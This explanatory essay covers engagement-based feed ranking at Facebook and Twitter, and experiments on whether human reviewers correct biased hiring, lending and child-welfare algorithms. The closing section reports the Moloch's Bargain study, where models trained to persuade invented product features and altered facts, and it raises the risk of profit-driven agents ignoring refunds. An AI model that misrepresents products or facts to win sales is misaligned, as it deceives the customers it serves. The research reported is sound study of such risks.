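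Changing the weights can reverse the order. If a comment counted for less than 3.75 points, the photos would come first. The company could also predict whether the user would say they want to see such a post, and add that prediction to the score. If the predicted chance is 70% for the photos and 20% for the insult, any weight above 2.1 on the prediction puts the photos first. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so engagement remains the main target.

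### Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions"

Rachel Metz of CNN Business reported from internal documents that people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less in late 2017 than before. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that product managers for the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, would now aim to help people interact with friends and family rather than find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

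*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents, found a second motive that the company publicised less. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether if engagement kept falling.

The new measure was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a message earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

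The 2018 change was itself a human review of the objective, and it replaced one proxy with another partly for users' well-being. The change partly worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But a comment can be part of a quarrel, so counting comments is a poor way to measure meaning. Pan and colleagues would call this a wrong ontology. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

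Publishers and politicians adapted to the new weights. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed list about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

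These people had reasons of their own to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame software for its insults. However, Facebook's own researchers concluded that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Separately, Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns.

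#### The angry emoji

From 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. Its researchers soon suspected that this would favour controversial posts, and one employee warned that it could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news (Machine Learning Times, *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*).

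The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the other emojis had the same weight as "angry" and that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often. "Love" therefore did far more to promote posts overall. But a post that mainly made people angry still got five points for each angry reaction.

Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. If every predicted reaction to the insult in the example above were angry, this change would lower its score to 1.85. The insult would still score higher than the photos because of the comments.

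### What staff proposed and what Zuckerberg decided

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The company's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the ranking that raised a post's score if people further down the reshare chain were likely to comment on it or share it again. Suppose the user in the example has a 2% chance of resharing the insult, and each reshare leads to 50 more points of interaction among other people. Downstream MSI would add one point to the insult's score, although those interactions do nothing for this user.

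Hagey and Horwitz report what happened to three proposals to reduce the influence of predicted engagement:

| Change | Decision | Recorded grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020 | Early tests reduced the spread of false content |
| Extend this to other subjects | Not adopted broadly in April 2020 | Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI |
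| Put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Tests expanded in August 2021 | For sensitive subjects, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits |

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem and briefed Zuckerberg, explained the second decision in a memo. She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

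Under this condition, any fix for MSI was itself judged by its effect on MSI. A fix that shows people fewer posts they will argue about is likely to reduce comments, so the better it works, the more likely it is to be rejected. Zuckerberg may have believed that MSI still represented something good for users, as he had said in 2018, but by 2020 he had evidence from his own staff that it often didn't.

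Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, disputed the Journal's account. Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the series contained deliberate mischaracterisations, and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. A spokesperson said that Facebook had tested several versions of MSI before launching it, according to an article carried by the Brazilian news outlet Canal Meio. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades.

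The documents partly support Clegg, since Facebook did act on its researchers' findings about civic and health posts, but they also show that the company limited the fix to protect engagement. Facebook's researchers recognised the harm and had time to study it, but they needed Zuckerberg's approval to change the ranking. In contrast, the hospital doctors who reviewed patients for extra care could choose whom to enrol but could not easily see the bias.

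Publicity may also have made this kind of review harder. Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback* reported that, after the leaks, Facebook acknowledged changing its research operations but promised to keep studying its effects on users.

People also disagree about what a better objective would be. Republican politicians complained to Facebook about the 2018 change, and Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's 2016 digital campaign, called "healthy" a cover word for reducing the reach of conservative videos. The conservative site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while ABC News lost 12%. The difference doesn't show that Facebook intended to disadvantage conservatives, but any change to the weights will move some political speech up and some down.

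### Why removing posts leaves the ranking unchanged

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta says its feeds are the work of two groups of employees. One group develops and applies its content moderation policies, and the other designs the algorithms that select and rank posts. Moderators review the output, while researchers who question the ranking weights review the objective.

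Moderators remove posts that break a rule, but many posts that start arguments break none. Even when a moderator removes the insulting post in the example, the software replaces it with the next post in the ranking, which it scored with the same weights. If a publisher produces ten such posts a week and moderators remove one, the other nine can still outrank the holiday photos, and the publisher still has a reason to write more.

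Moderators also often act too late. The data scientist who wanted to limit deep reshares wrote that harmful posts could go viral before the company caught them. Limiting reshares would slow such posts before anyone had identified them.

Platforms with better weights would still need moderators. A threat or a fraudulent advertisement can do serious harm even if the software shows it to only a few people, so somebody has to remove it.

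### What Twitter users said they wanted

The Facebook documents mostly record the opinions of staff and publishers. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured the effect of engagement ranking directly by asking 806 American Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds.

A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person questions about each tweet, such as whether they wanted to see more like it. The second set came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so those choices alone could not explain a difference between the two sets.

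The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political out-group | −0.17 |
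| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The ranking therefore showed people political tweets that they wanted less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, engagement was a poor guide to what users said they valued. Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection across all subjects, so the ranking probably served them better on non-political tweets.

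#### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per user. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer tweets attacking Democrats but about as many attacking Republicans, and fewer tweets from Republicans in general. What users say they want can therefore leave out something that matters to society, such as hearing from political opponents. People's views of the two sides were also about the same after this feed as after Twitter's ranking.

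As a possible remedy, Milli and colleagues broke ties in preference score by choosing tweets without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A platform would have many more than 20 tweets to choose from, so it might also find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they rated every tweet, although they would normally scroll past some. The study also measured reactions to individual tweets, so it can't show whether months of using such a feed would change what people think of their political opponents.

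### What happens when the ranking changes

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested longer exposure by changing the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension intercepted each feed and applied one of five new rankings, or left it unchanged for a control group. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views. The final sample had 9,386 people.

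The new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by an average of about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing in the United States by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction was equal to about two and a half years' growth. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

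The case for the new rankings is therefore modest. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation is only just statistically significant, so chance could account for it. That is less likely because polarisation fell under all five rankings, and an earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues produced a fall of 2.1 points.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when their feeds included added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. People may enjoy a feed less even if it makes them less hostile to political opponents.

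The effect on engagement differed by platform, with people spending about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not already maximising the time desktop users spent there, since a change designed for another purpose raised it. A company that refuses to test such changes because it expects to lose engagement may be wrong, even though engagement is the proxy it optimises.

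#### Evidence that ranking matters less than critics think

Several large experiments conducted with Meta found no effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues cite one that put Facebook and Instagram users back on chronological feeds and another that removed reshared posts. Neither detectably changed users' political attitudes. The fix that Facebook's data scientist proposed in 2019 might still have spared users some false or violent posts by reducing reshares, but the second experiment gives little reason to expect that it would have made them think better of their opponents. A 2026 study of X also found that switching people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds didn't change affective polarisation, meaning hostility between supporters of opposing parties.

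Milli and colleagues mention studies that similarly corrected a popular theory about YouTube. The studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, whereas critics had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. The Polish party made its posts more negative because of what Facebook rewarded across millions of feeds, and changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers would have given it no reason to stop. The null results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months does little to their politics, but they can't rule out that engagement ranking changes what politicians and publishers write.

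### Courts and regulators by late 2026

Recent legal action has mostly concerned compulsive use by children and teenagers, not divisive posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, in the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). By the end of October it had settled with both teenagers in the next Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

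In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty of $25 billion, but that case was about misleading statements on privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. In July, European Union regulators made a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook have addictive design features (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

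The most detailed remedy is a proposed settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general, worth up to $17 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists its terms, which were subject to court approval when he announced them in August. They include:

- a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift
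- no display of the number of likes or reactions to users under 18
- an option for users under 18 to choose a feed that isn't personalised
- an independent auditor with broad access to information

The daily limit would fall to one hour if other platforms accepted similar terms. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to do so, saying the protections would be truly effective only if those platforms joined.

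Most of these terms limit how long teenagers can use the apps and what they see there. The software can still rank posts by predicted engagement during the two permitted hours, and it can still count likes when the totals are hidden from users. Only the non-personalised feed removes the engagement objective, and teenagers have to choose it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticises the settlement for making this feed optional and for letting Meta use behavioural data to keep people on its apps.

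Unlike Facebook's researchers, the auditor could take its concerns to the attorneys general without Meta's approval. But its job would be to check that Meta complied with the settlement, so it could report a missing time limit more easily than a badly chosen weight.

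## Hiring and lending: a randomised test of human oversight

European law relies on human reviewers to protect people from unfair automated decisions, including decisions about jobs and loans. In 2023 the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested whether reviewers provide that protection. It randomly assigned 1,411 professionals to choose applicants with help from a system designed to be fair, with help from a discriminatory system, or alone. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using.

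### What European law expects of reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them, as the refusal of a loan can. Exceptions apply, for example when the person consents, but the person can then usually ask for a human to step in. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write in *Crediting Humans* that the rule has led companies to add people to automated processes as a formality. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that adding a person doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 if that person "draws strongly" on an automated score, so the article still covers loan refusals by a clerk who rejects everyone below a certain score.

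Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for recruiting staff and assessing borrowers. It requires that a reviewer be able to interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. The purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so reviewers are expected to do more than catch inaccurate predictions.

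The EU AI Act gives reviewers little help in deciding what is fair. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, found that its 144 pages mention fairness only five times and that the binding part never defines it. They also criticise the Act for not setting rules on how an organisation should run its oversight or how long a person may keep doing it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a reviewer of hiring decisions is not bound by the developer's statistical definition of fairness and should consider EU non-discrimination law instead. Courts have mostly applied that law by looking at the context of each case. It may therefore be hard for a reviewer to tell whether a recommendation is discriminatory, or for an auditor to tell whether the reviewer accepted it too quickly.

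None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Reviewers must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The directive also requires a form of objective review in addition to this output review. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions together with workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or,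 if necessary, abandon it.

### How the experiment worked

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants, so that the professionals' choices would affect real people. Each applicant did two tasks. In the task used for hiring, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 sets right on average. In the task used for lending, they decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points and a project turned these into 300. They chose to repay 108 points on average, with choices ranging from nothing to all 300.

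The researchers then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30% for each task. The fair models used age, education, income and an "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The researchers first tried giving some training examples more weight than others, but this technique couldn't protect both gender and nationality at once, so they removed both characteristics instead. This lowered the models' accuracy from about 92% to 85%. Removing a characteristic also doesn't guarantee fairness. The hospital software was unfair to Black patients even though it never used race.

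In an experiment in the summer of 2023, human resources professionals chose whom to hire and banking professionals chose whom to lend to. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 decided alone, 474 used a fair system and 477 used a discriminatory one. Each participant picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the two applicants differed in gender or nationality.

The systems gave each applicant an overall grade, from a double minus to a double plus, and a grade for each characteristic. The discriminatory system could show a plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female". Before choosing, its users read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and had to answer a question to check that they understood this.

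The researchers paid each professional according to the performance of one applicant the professional had chosen. An employer earned four points for every sum the applicant got right, minus the applicant's wage of 100 points. A lender earned whatever the borrower repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

### What the professionals chose

Without a system, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. They chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 47% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant by itself. However, they tended to favour compatriots. Germans chose the Italian an estimated 44% of the time, compared with 51% for Italians.

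Professionals who had a system mostly ignored it. Even when the two grades were as far apart as the experiment allowed, they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair system more, but found no difference. The professionals also rated the two systems as equally fair.

Ignoring the advice cost them money:

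| | Hiring: correct sums | Lending: points repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without a system | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the fair system | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair system | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Chosen with the discriminatory system | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the discriminatory system | 64.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals did no better with a system than without one, and no better than if they had picked applicants at random. (The recommendations may look better here than they would with new applicants, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of people.)

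The systems had little influence, but the discriminatory one made some choices less fair by lowering the share of Italians chosen. This effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. The fair system ignored nationality but did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

The results for gender are less clear. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the discriminatory system turned this preference into discrimination against women. The longer report is more cautious in places, describing both systems as reducing the preference for women and finding a reversal mainly among male professionals. Since even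 the strongest recommendations moved choices by only about five percentage points, these shifts were probably small.

#### Did people misuse the fair system?

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory that accurate, unbiased advice can increase discrimination. Suppose a manager will hire a woman over a man only if she seems at least two points better. Her true score is 7 and his is 6. If the manager judges alone and mistakenly estimates 8 and 5, she gets the job. If a fair system corrects these estimates, the gap shrinks to one point and he gets the job.

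The experiment found no sign of this. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, but the preference had about the same influence whether or not they had a system. This qualifies the conference paper's conclusion that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, since having a fair system to override didn't make those preferences matter more.

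### What they said about their employers

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals and showed them recommendations from both kinds of system. Some accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another would use company policy to decide whether a criterion was acceptable.

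In the main experiment, professionals rated fairness about as important as efficiency. The interviews suggest that when the two conflict, many put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common this is, but the answers match how lenders measure success. Züger and colleagues describe a good credit decision, from a lender's point of view, as one that is at least profitable, legally compliant and unlikely to end in default. This definition includes non-discrimination only as far as the law requires it, unless the lender adds it as a further standard.

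The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. They rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, so they couldn't tell whether their judgement or the system's was better.

### How the design may have affected the results

Telling people that a system may discriminate should make them more careful. In many workplaces reviewers don't know this, so reviewers in the experiment may have resisted bias better than reviewers usually do. But the warning could also have backfired, because the screen showed gender as a graded characteristic alongside education and income, which may have made it look like a legitimate reason to choose someone.

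The stakes were small. Employers earned about €6 on average, and following the discriminatory system would have brought them roughly 84 cents more, and lenders 43 cents more. With so little to gain, people may have clicked through the pairs without much thought, which would weaken both the system's influence and any effort to correct it. A real manager would have more reason to be careful, because a rejected applicant loses a salary rather than a €4.30 wage, but the manager could also lose far more than 84 cents by defying an employer's system.

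Paying people for performance probably encouraged them to follow the discriminatory system, because its recommendations were worth more than the fair system's, by about 62 cents in hiring. Nobody earned anything by treating applicants equally. A bonus for fairness might have produced more corrections, but it would have made the experiment less like most workplaces. The professionals still gave up most of the money they could have earned by following the advice, so payment can't have been their only motive.

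The professionals in the experiment also saw only the same six characteristics as the discriminatory system. They could not read a CV, talk to an applicant or ask why someone's income was low. Such information can be one of a reviewer's main advantages, and several interviewees said it was what they could add. The design may therefore underestimate what a recruiter can do after a proper interview.

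#### Compared with what?

Gaudeul and colleagues mainly compare professionals who had a system with professionals who decided alone. Human oversight looks better when the reviewers' decisions are compared with what the system would have decided alone.

Suppose a system recommends the man in 80 of 100 pairs, and reviewers follow 55% of its recommendations for men and for women. They choose 44 of the 80 recommended men, and another 9 men by rejecting recommended women. Men get 53 of the 100 jobs instead of 80. The reviewers have removed most of the bias without noticing it, because they gave the advice little weight. They would give a fair system's advice just as little weight, so this is not a reliable safeguard.

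The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early account of the experiment by the JRC's team, stressed that reviewers largely ignored the systems. The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that reviewers were equally likely to follow a fair system and an unfair one. Both findings are true, but they suggest different remedies. Training reviewers to trust the system more would help if it were fair and do harm if it weren't.

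### What other research on oversight has found

Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and found that they depend on people doing things that, according to most of the research, they can't do reliably. Such policies can also make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. He also proposes that the public be able to examine that case before the agency goes ahead.

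A recent study supports Green's concern about appearances. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to judge the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, the gap disappeared, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. A company could therefore gain most of the public trust that human review brings while paying for hardly any review.

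Research on accuracy is more mixed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images.

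Most of these experiments scored performance on a set task, so the meta-analysis is mainly evidence about the measured objective. The system alone would have chosen better performers than the JRC's professionals did with its help, which fits the meta-analysis's second finding. Contrary to the first finding, the professionals did no better with the system than without it.

#### When reviewers follow a biased system

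People sometimes follow a hiring system more closely than the JRC's professionals did. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports on an experiment covering 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the AI's recommendations favored one racial group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The effect was strongest for high-status jobs.

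Distrusting the AI did little to protect people from its influence. When the bias was severe, even people who considered the AI poor or unimportant changed their decisions by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. The JRC's professionals may have been harder to influence because they had just stated their own preferences and read how the system worked, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Together they show that how often people follow a system can vary widely, so a result from one screen and task does not reliably predict the result from another.

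#### When following the system helps

Human reviewers can also be the source of the bias. In *Does artificial intelligence help or hurt gender diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci tested an AI assessment tool in field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Evaluators rated women lower than men unless they were shown the AI's scores. Women were also more likely to finish an application when they knew an AI would assess it, partly because they expected human assessors to be biased. The researchers estimated that the AI would have to be substantially biased against women before using it reduced gender diversity.

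Fairness improved in this case because evaluators let the system influence them. An employer who told them to be sceptical of every score might have brought the gap back.

### Child-welfare workers who corrected the scores

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can reduce harm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, an algorithm has used public records to score the family's risk from 1 to 20.

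For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out what the scores should have been and checked whether workers treated the wrong ones differently. The tool influenced workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

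In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed workers. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of cases investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

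A smaller gap doesn't prove that workers corrected the right cases, because reversing recommendations at random also narrows a gap. If workers had reversed a random 27.5% of the recommendations, a gap of 20 points would have shrunk to 9. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm handled badly, which suggests they were more selective than that. The study of the technical fault is stronger evidence of selective judgement, because workers departed from the tool more often when it was wrong, but it concerns errors in the scores rather than racial bias.

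Accuracy matters as well as equal investigation rates, because an unnecessary investigation can harm a family and a missed case can leave a child in danger. Cheng and colleagues found the workers' effect on accuracy harder to interpret than their effect on the racial gap, partly because the results depend on how accuracy is measured.

### Why some reviewers succeed

The hotline workers had information that the algorithm lacked. They had heard the caller's allegations, and they could look at a family's records and notice that a score didn't fit. The JRC's professionals had only their own opinions to compare a grade with. Like the hotline workers, Zalando's managers seem to have helped most when they knew something about a product that the company's pricing system couldn't act on.

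Extra information isn't enough by itself for reviewers to correct an automated system. The hospital doctors who reviewed risk scores knew their patients, but barely changed the racial make-up of the programme. One reason may be that each doctor saw only some of the patients competing for places, whereas a hotline worker can judge the danger to a child from a single case.

The workers also had a reason to depart from the score, because their job was to decide which children might be at risk and a wrong score made that harder. The JRC paid its professionals for sums and repayments, so they would have had to correct a bias against women or Italians on their own initiative. Article 14 gives a reviewer the power to reject a recommendation, but a company can comply and still judge its recruiters only by how quickly they fill vacancies.

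Züger and colleagues suggest recognising special cases as a separate role for people in automated lending. A loan officer could, for instance, look into an application from someone whose income fell during a year of parental leave. This role uses the reviewer's ability to find information the system lacks. It would do less to correct a small bias spread over thousands of ordinary applications.

An individual reviewer has almost no chance of noticing such a bias. Suppose a recruiter with the JRC professionals' slight preference for women chooses between a man and a woman six times. On average, the recruiter will choose 3.25 women instead of 3. A company would need records of more than 500 such choices to distinguish this preference clearly from chance. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the combined decisions of people and systems, because testing the software alone would miss any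 bias that reviewers add. The regular evaluations in the Platform Work Directive could find such a pattern if platforms keep the records and compare results across groups.

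## AI agents told to sell or make a profit

A pricing program can only set a price, so its owner can cap that price and know roughly how bad the result could be. A language model running a shop can also write advertisements, bargain with suppliers, answer complaints and plan months ahead. It can therefore raise profit in ways nobody foresaw when setting the target, such as inventing a product feature or ignoring a customer who is owed a refund. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy depends on listing what might suffer, and that list is much harder to write for an agent that can put anything in an email.

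### Training a model on what persuades people

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model read an electronic product's Amazon description and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred, using 1,024 products. For the other tasks, the models wrote campaign statements from real candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

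The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source, but the training rewarded only winning.

El and Zou then gave the trained and untrained models 1,024 new items per task and had the simulated audience choose between their messages. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each message for misleading content. For sales, it judged whether the pitch was likely to count as an unfair or deceptive practice. For elections and social media, it looked for numbers that were not in the source. The results with text feedback were:

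| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages, before | Misleading messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The campaign statements also contained more populist language, and the posts contained more encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

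Training can make a model less honest even if no one directly rewards false claims. Suppose 2% of a model's sales pitches contain an invented feature, and these pitches win 60% of their contests against honest ones. About 2.4% of the winning pitches will then contain one. A model trained on the winners therefore learns from examples that are, on average, slightly less honest than the pitches it wrote.

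The increases in misrepresentation are less dramatic than the percentages usually quoted from the paper suggest. Its abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 percentage points in simulated contests raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For Qwen, the increase in the sales task amounts to about four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The increase in its misleading social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to dismiss.

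#### The limits of a simulated audience

The simulated customers were all the same model, GPT-4o-mini, playing different characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaign statements rose again, by averages of 18% and 19% respectively. But invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results for sales and populism therefore seem more reliable than the others.

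El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The participants preferred the trained version's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices, very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the extra persuasion came from false claims.

Neither audience faced the consequences of its choice. A real customer who receives a case that isn't silicone can return it, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims, which could reduce the problem. Their measure of success ends at the first purchase, so it has the same error of scope as the one used by the program in the shop with two prices.

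The checks are also approximate. Human reviewers agreed with them on 88 of 100 examples, but a check for numbers missing from the source counts a figure the model added even if it is true, and misses a false statement that contains no number.

Training like this takes one to two hours on a single chip, so many companies could do it. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model in the same way, OpenAI's system limited which objectives they could use, rejecting the election task as unsafe but accepting the sales and social media tasks.

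### A shop that gave away its stock

In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves. The agent chose the products, set the prices and used a chat service to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, called it "the owner of a vending machine" and told it to generate profits.

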